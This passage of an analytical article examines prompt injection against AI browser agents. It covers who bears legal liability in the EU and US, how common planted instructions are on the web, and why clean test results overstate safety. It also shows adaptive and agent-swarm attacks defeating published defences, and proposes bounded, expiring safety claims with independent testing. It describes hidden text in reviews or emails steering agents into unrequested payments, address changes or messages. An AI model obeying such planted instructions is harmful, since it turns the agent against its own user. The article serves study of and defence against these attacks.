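| €2,000 sent to the attacker | Not on its own | A refund from the bank under payment law |

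Even a user who loses photos may recover little in court. Under the directive's recitals, deleted data causes no material loss if the user can restore it free of charge, for example from a backup. Compensation for the sentimental value of permanently lost pictures depends on national law. An accountancy firm that lost its clients' files couldn't claim under the directive.

For the messages, the General Data Protection Regulation allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear that the data will be misused can be enough. The organisation responsible for the data has to prove that its security was appropriate, but a successful attack doesn't by itself show that it wasn't. Someone suing over a browser agent would also have to establish that its maker was legally responsible for the messages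 the agent handled on the user's instructions.

Banks generally have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank could argue that the customer deliberately gave the agent access to the account. Courts would have to decide whether permission to sort an inbox, or to use a banking site, amounts to consent to a payment that a stranger requested.

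### Who pays when several companies built the agent

If one company makes both the model and the product, the consumer has one obvious defendant. With Comet, the consumer could sue Perplexity as the manufacturer of the whole product. The model's supplier could also be liable if its model was a defective component that made Comet defective. If both are liable, the consumer can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can divide the loss between themselves.

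The directive therefore closes much of the responsibility gap without requiring one company to own both the model and the browser agent. Perplexity can't avoid liability by blaming a model provider. It may struggle to recover its costs from that provider, which can argue that it supplied the model for use with safeguards and that Perplexity's were inadequate. Anthropic has no outside model supplier to share the cost with.

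If a defect and an attacker's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the consumer the full amount. But a court can reduce the award if the consumer was also at fault, and the company would probably cite its instructions to monitor the agent as evidence of that fault. The further those instructions go beyond what an ordinary person can do, the weaker that argument becomes.

Proving a defect is probably the consumer's hardest task. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. That doesn't mean perfect safety, so an agent that failed against one attack in 1,290 during testing might meet the standard even though it failed this consumer. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this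 kind of damage. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't itself provide compensation, but once its main rules apply, a breach of them could help a consumer win it.

### What "unsolved" means for the defence

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence does not cover a defect that was discoverable but that nobody knew how to fix. When OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection "unsolved" at the launch of Atlas, he confirmed that OpenAI knew of the general problem.

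OpenAI could argue that it knew about prompt injection in general but could not have discovered the particular wording in this email. Germany's highest civil court considered a similar question under the old directive in 2009, after a car's airbags inflated without a crash. It held that the defence depends on whether the manufacturer could have known of the general danger in the design, not the specific fault in one product. If courts apply that reasoning to browser agents, new wording won't give OpenAI a defence. The judgment doesn't bind courts in other countries, and it concerned a physical product.

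The defence is also harder to use for software that the manufacturer keeps updating, because the directive covers what was discoverable for as long as the product remained under the manufacturer's control. An AI company that runs the model on its own servers and can replace it at any time keeps that control for as long as it sells the agent. Once researchers publish an attack technique, the company may therefore be unable to use the defence, even if nobody could have known about the technique at launch.

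But the same public statement could help the company earlier in the case. If everybody knows that planted text can manipulate browser agents, the company can argue that people aren't entitled to expect complete protection, so an occasional failure doesn't make the agent defective. Under the directive, courts must consider how a product was presented, including its warnings and instructions. According to its recitals, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

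A court would probably look at the product's advertising as well as its warnings. Google suggests using auto browse to book travel, draft messages and help with online finance chores. If a company invites customers to use an agent for such tasks, a general warning about prompt injection gives them little reason to expect less safety.

### United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to the EU directive. Product liability is mainly state law, and courts haven't consistently treated software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot to proceed in a case about a teenager's death. The parties later settled, so the case produced no final judgment on liability. Many states also don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, which is an added difficulty for users of browser agents.

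Contract law partly settles who bears the loss for purchases. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which an "electronic agent" can form a contract without anyone reviewing the transaction. A shop can therefore argue that the agent's order binds the user. The drafters had simpler automated systems in mind, and the Act doesn't directly address an agent that follows a stranger's instructions. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns an agent's access to a store, not a user's loss (reported at its filing in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

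The bank may have to bear the loss if an attack makes the agent transfer money. Federal rules limit a consumer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer if the consumer reports it in time. OpenAI's terms tell users to report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. But the rules generally don't protect a consumer who gave another person the means of access to the account, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Lawyers can argue about whether an AI agent counts as a person here, and whether the attacker, who never had the user's permission, really initiated the transfer.

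A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would apply to a user whose agent harmed someone else as well as to the company that built the agent. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable, so an AI company could blame the attacker, though its own warnings about prompt injection would make the attack look foreseeable.

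No US appeals court appears to have decided who pays when planted text makes an agent harm its own user.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company can deceive customers by exaggerating how safe its product is, so it matters whether a published attack rate describes the agent people use. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Consumers can't easily avoid a hidden instruction, whatever the terms of service require. But in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers, so a successful case could force a company to change its agent without repaying the people it harmed.

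## Can one company's claim about the whole web be given limits?

A court or regulator that has to decide whether a browser agent was safe enough will want to know how often a hostile page leads to harm. For any one page, three chances multiplied together give the answer:

chance of harm = chance that the attack reaches the model × chance that the model then complies × chance that the product then carries out the action

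Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer paper on a supplier's site, where a stranger has planted an instruction in a product review to change the delivery address. Screening may remove the review before the model reads it. If the model does read it, the model may ignore the instruction. If the model complies, the agent's software may still refuse to change the address, or may ask the manager first.

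When one company supplies the model and another builds the agent, each has to make assumptions about the other's part. The model provider can measure how often the model obeys instructions hidden in web pages, but it has to guess how the deployer will present those pages to the model. In 5,200 trials for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained planted instructions. Compliance reached 8% for some smaller models when the pages were given as plain text, but was between 0.2% and 1.1% in formats that kept the page's structure. A provider that tested only with structured pages could honestly report a rate of about 1% for a model that fails several times as often in a product that strips pages to plain text.

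Conversely, the deployer can test its safeguards on the actions today's model proposes, but the provider may then release a version that proposes different ones.

A company that owns both the model and the safeguards can plant the review, run the finished agent and count the changed addresses. This tests the two together, so nobody has to assume that they fail independently. A deployer can run the same test with a licensed model, but the result may go out of date whenever the provider changes the model. An integrated company decides when the model changes and can test the new one first.

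Neither arrangement controls how many hostile pages the agent encounters, and the harm over a year depends on that number as much as on the other three.

### How many hostile pages there are

Few pages on the public web seem to contain hidden attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After discarding tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

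Site operators had planted about four-fifths of these instructions themselves, often to stop AI systems from using their content or to expose bots. Most of the instructions were not attempts at theft. The most common template is an instruction for any AI that reads the page to return random numbers. Comments and other contributions from ordinary users accounted for only 1.8% of the instructions.

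An agent that opens 50 public pages a day would encounter a planted instruction about once every seven years if eight in a million pages contained one. A million such agents would encounter about 150,000 a year, and most of those instructions would be harmless even if the agents obeyed them.

This estimate leaves out the places where an attack is most likely to matter. Common Crawl contains no private inboxes and skips pages that require a login. The survey also searched for familiar phrases, so it missed attacks that avoid them, and a capable attacker has good reason to avoid phrases that models have learned to reject. The survey therefore mostly counted the attacks that current agents resist best. Perplexity's collection of pages that a deployed agent had read is closer to the evidence needed for a safety case, and new kinds of attack were still appearing in it in September 2026.

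Google also scanned successive versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude, and Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it took the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organised tooling.

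Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that by July the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described criminals developing tools for attacking agents this way. A count based on Khodayari and colleagues' October 2025 snapshot therefore can't support a claim about 2027.

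### What a clean test can prove

With its safeguards on, Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in Anthropic's 129 test environments. Suppose these had been 129 independent trials, each drawn at random from the attacks that the agent will meet in use. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes at all is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 129 times. With p at 2.3%, this comes to about 5%. A higher true rate would make such a clean result even less likely, so statisticians would put the 95% upper limit at about 2.3%. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.)

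Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, or 1,290 in all. If those attempts were independent, they would lower the limit to 0.23%, but repeated attempts on one scenario are not independent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%. In some scenarios, attacks evidently kept failing however often they were repeated, and more attempts on those scenarios reveal little about others.

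A test's count of different attacks can also be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, warns that a large number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

Even the limit of 2.3% assumes random selection, but Anthropic chose the 129 environments. It could hardly have selected them at random, because nobody has a list of the pages an agent will open next year, as a pollster has an electoral register. Some of the people who write those pages will also have studied the agent in order to defeat it.

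Testers also cannot try every possible instruction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that an instruction of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) could take about 10 to the power of 250 forms, though nearly all would be gibberish. They sort the methods that work into six classes, according to how the text misleads the model, so a tester could try to cover the methods instead of the wordings. But they found that widely used tests of agents covered only some of the methods, and that the attackers in one public competition favoured methods that such tests neglected.

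A low rate can still produce many victims. At 0.3% per attack, the highest rate Anthropic published in August for a current model with all its safeguards, at least one of 100 independent attacks would succeed about 26% of the time. A spammer can send a million emails in a day, and a million attacks would produce about 3,000 successes on average. Only the 26% depends on the attacks being independent, because the average number of successes is the same whether or not they cluster. At the same rate, the 150,000 planted instructions in the earlier estimate would succeed about 450 times in a year.

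### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested how far people could trust published attack rates. They took 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted known attack methods to each one, using plenty of computing power. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

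Two of the defences that failed are similar to measures used in browser agents. Spotlighting used markers to separate trusted text from outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, had a failure rate of 2% against fixed attacks and 96% against adaptive ones.

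The original tests had used attacks that existed before the defence did. Nasr and colleagues titled their paper "The Attacker Moves Second" because an attacker who can study a finished defence has an advantage. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Both the participants and an automated search attacked a selection of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

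Adaptation doesn't always make so much difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged across several defences on one small model, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The strongest commercial models have also improved since 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant pace, so there were still more to find when the competition ended. By autumn 2026, though, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed against less than 1% of the attacks carried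 over from the competition.

In November, a team at Google DeepMind showed that the problem was not close to being solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents worked together on each attack. They formed eight teams, shared notes and could see which attempts had come closest. Each agent had 20 tries, for a total of 320. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model use a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request, such as one for recording somebody's blood pressure while the model was booking a tutoring session.

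The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted for the first 150 tries in 87% of the scenarios and for all 320 tries in 66%. Argon itself had written those attacks. When three weaker Gemini models ran the attacks, Argon resisted for 150 tries in every scenario. The defending model was the same in both cases, so the 13-percentage-point difference came from the stronger attacker. A company that tested only with the weaker attackers would therefore have reported 100% resistance over 150 tries.

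These rates don't describe Gemini in Chrome, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences outside the model and used simulated tools. The attackers' goals were also harmless in themselves, which may have made the model less likely to recognise the attacks. Of the three factors, the test measured only the second.

### Six ways to limit the claim

A company can't shrink what OpenAI calls an "effectively unbounded" attack surface, but it can narrow its claims about its agent in the six ways listed in the table.

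| Limit | What the company can then assert | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sites only | The agent opens only the sites on a list, and testers have examined each one | Open-ended research, and the work of keeping the list up to date |
| Logged-out use | A hijacked agent can't get into the user's accounts | Email, most shopping and most office work |
| Barred actions | The agent can't pay, send or delete, whatever it reads | The user has to finish those steps |
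| Rules enforced by code | Certain data can't reach certain places, provided the code and its settings are right | Some tasks fail, and the agent may run more slowly or cost more |
| Named attacker budget | A stated attacker with a stated number of tries succeeds in no more than a stated share of cases | Expensive tests that don't cover a stronger attacker |
| Expiry date with monitoring | The evidence applies to this version until a stated date | Repeated tests, records of what users do, and perhaps withdrawing a feature |

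A list of approved sites is the easiest limit to understand, but a single page often contains material from several companies. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites a finding that third parties appear on 92% of pages. On the 1,270 real pages Iqbal examined, browsers' standard way of tracking origins attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Chrome's site limits depend on those origins, so an advert that a script writes into a shop's page could be treated as the shop's own text.

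Iqbal's remedy, INTACT, shows the model one element of a page at a time, so the text of an advert can affect what the agent does with the advert but not with the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could only produce a request for the user's consent. The method disrupted 3.7% of tasks. But it assumes the site itself is honest, and it wouldn't label a stranger's review as third-party text if the site's own server delivered it.

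Keeping the agent logged out of the user's accounts and barring it from certain actions limit the damage an attack can do, even if no one predicted the attack. If the agent has no way to send email, a planted instruction can't make it send a resignation letter. The instruction can still make the agent mislead the user, for example by recommending the attacker's product. These limits also remove many of the abilities the companies advertise.

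Rules enforced by code can preserve more of the agent's usefulness. A system called CaMeL tags each piece of data with its source and checks the tags before any tool runs. In a standard test, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also used nearly three times as much input and output text, which raises the cost of each task.

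Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most such systems only with fixed attacks, the method that made so many earlier defences look strong. So they used their knowledge of how one of the systems, Progent, worked to adapt an attack to it. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the test used a small model and a single handwritten type of attack.

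Code works best when it can recognise exactly what it has to stop. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on models that were meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can look for a known password, but not for an order the manager didn't want.

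Describing the attacker's resources makes a test result less misleading, but it doesn't make the agent safer. The claim "Gemini 4 Argon resists in 87% of scenarios" means little alone. It becomes usable once the company adds that the attacker was another copy of Argon with 150 tries and that the safeguards were off. A buyer can then judge whether real attackers are likely to have more or fewer resources. A criminal may be able to subscribe to the same product and practise on it privately, so 150 tries is a plausible assumption.

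All these claims go out of date. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and move on. If Anthropic had given the 1.4% rate it published in November 2025 a three-month expiry date, it would have expired in February 2026, well before the company showed that newer attacks beat the same safeguards about one time in six.

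Monitoring can show that a claim has failed before it expires. An integrated company is well placed to monitor because it sees both the agent's actions and the model's output. But it can't rely on users to complain, because they may not notice an attack. Most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition required the attacker to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply, and more than 8,000 attacks succeeded.

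### An unbounded claim and a bounded one

A company might make this claim at the top of a safety case:

*Users can safely send the agent to any website.*

For the office manager's orders, it could instead claim:

*Until 31 March 2027, this version of the agent can safely reorder stock on the 12 supplier sites listed. It can't open other sites, send messages, or change payment or delivery details. If an attacker controls the product reviews and has 150 tries with the attack software named in the test report, the agent will place an order the user didn't request in fewer than 1% of tasks.*

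The two claims need very different evidence.

| Subject | Evidence for the unbounded claim | Evidence for the bounded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | A fair sample of everything the agent may read, including pages that don't exist yet | A record of who can add text to each of the 12 sites |
| Attacks | Results for every method that attackers may devise | Results for the named attacker against the complete product |
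| Actions | Tests of everything a logged-in user can do on any site | Code reviews and tests showing that the agent can't perform the barred actions |
| Time | Reasons to expect the results to hold for as long as the product is on sale | New tests after each change, and monitoring until the expiry date |

The company could collect the evidence needed for the bounded claim with considerable effort, but no company could do so for the unbounded one. It could draw ordering tasks at random from its customers' records, with their permission, and run the named attacker against each. If the attacker failed in all of 299 independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be just under 1%. If it succeeded once, the company would need 473 tasks to support the same limit. To claim at most one successful attack per million tasks, the company would need about three million tasks with no successful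 attack.

The company's agent might not meet the 1% limit. Argon failed in 13% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios within 150 tries. Safeguards would presumably lower that rate, and a thief has less reason to attack an agent that can't change a delivery address. If the rate were still too high, the company could stop the agent from reading product reviews or publish a limit higher than 1%.

The bounded claim doesn't cover the rest of the web. Someone who buys a general-purpose agent will probably use it on sites outside the list, and the company can't count those uses as safe because it made no claim about them. Vardanyan would instead build specialised agents with their limits written in code, so that customers could buy only what the company can vouch for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to accept that, since their agents appeal to customers mainly because they work almost anywhere.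 These companies could still publish a bounded claim for each of several modes and tell users plainly when they are leaving the tested conditions.

### Who checks

A company that writes its own claim, chooses the attacker and reports the result has an interest in the outcome. A separate company that licenses the model for its product has reason to look for weaknesses, because its customers will blame it for failures. Perplexity, for instance, commissioned an audit of Comet and later compared several companies' models on hostile pages. When one company builds both the model and the browser agent, no licensee has the same reason to test the finished product. Licensees can still test the underlying models, because Anthropic and OpenAI also license them to other companies, but Perplexity has no comparable reason to test the safeguards in Claude in Chrome.

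In practice, few deployers have published anything that would fill this role. Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. It could document third-party testing for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, all from companies that make both the model and the product. Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight of the Index's safety categories, also comes from such a company. Platforms for building business agents, which often use other companies' models, lacked information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents.

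The integrated companies disclosed more than most deployers. This may have more to do with their size and the attention they get than with integration. The Index also covered only public documents up to the end of 2025, and a deployer may test thoroughly without publishing the results, though customers can't rely on tests they don't know about.

Outsiders can take over part of the deployer's role. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting flaws. Such programmes and independent researchers are good at finding individual weaknesses. In July 2026, Constantin reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, with Claude in Chrome among the targets. But a bounty can't show how often attacks succeed. If nobody reports an attack for six months, the agent may be robust, or the reward may be too small. The company also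 decides which reports qualify, and Google's bounty for AI products excludes prompt injection.

An audit can examine the whole product, including code the public never sees. But the client usually chooses the scope and has a say over publication, and the findings may appear long after the product goes on sale, as they did with Comet.

Public competitions are more independent in some respects. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers hid the models' names so participants couldn't single out a company. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and shared the full results with government institutes in Britain and the United States. They plan to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and models. But the companies being tested helped pay for the competition, participants chose where to spend their effort, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the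 results. The competition also tested models in prepared scenarios, not the browser products that customers use.

Anyone checking a claim that names its attacker also needs access to that attacker. Developers of the strongest attack software mostly keep it private, with good reason, because criminals could use it. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that they could obtain and run. Against an older Gemini model with its outside defences on, that attacker succeeded in two of 80 scenarios, while their own method succeeded in six with only 25 tries. A company could therefore do well against the available attacker and still be vulnerable to attackers with better tools.

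A government institute could keep a strong attacker private, run it against each company's finished agent, and publish the results along with the attacker's budget. The British and American institutes could start with the competition's attacks, which they already receive. They would also have to repeat the tests as the products change. Anthropic alone released three new models between 1 September and 9 November 2026, and each could have made the previous test out of date.
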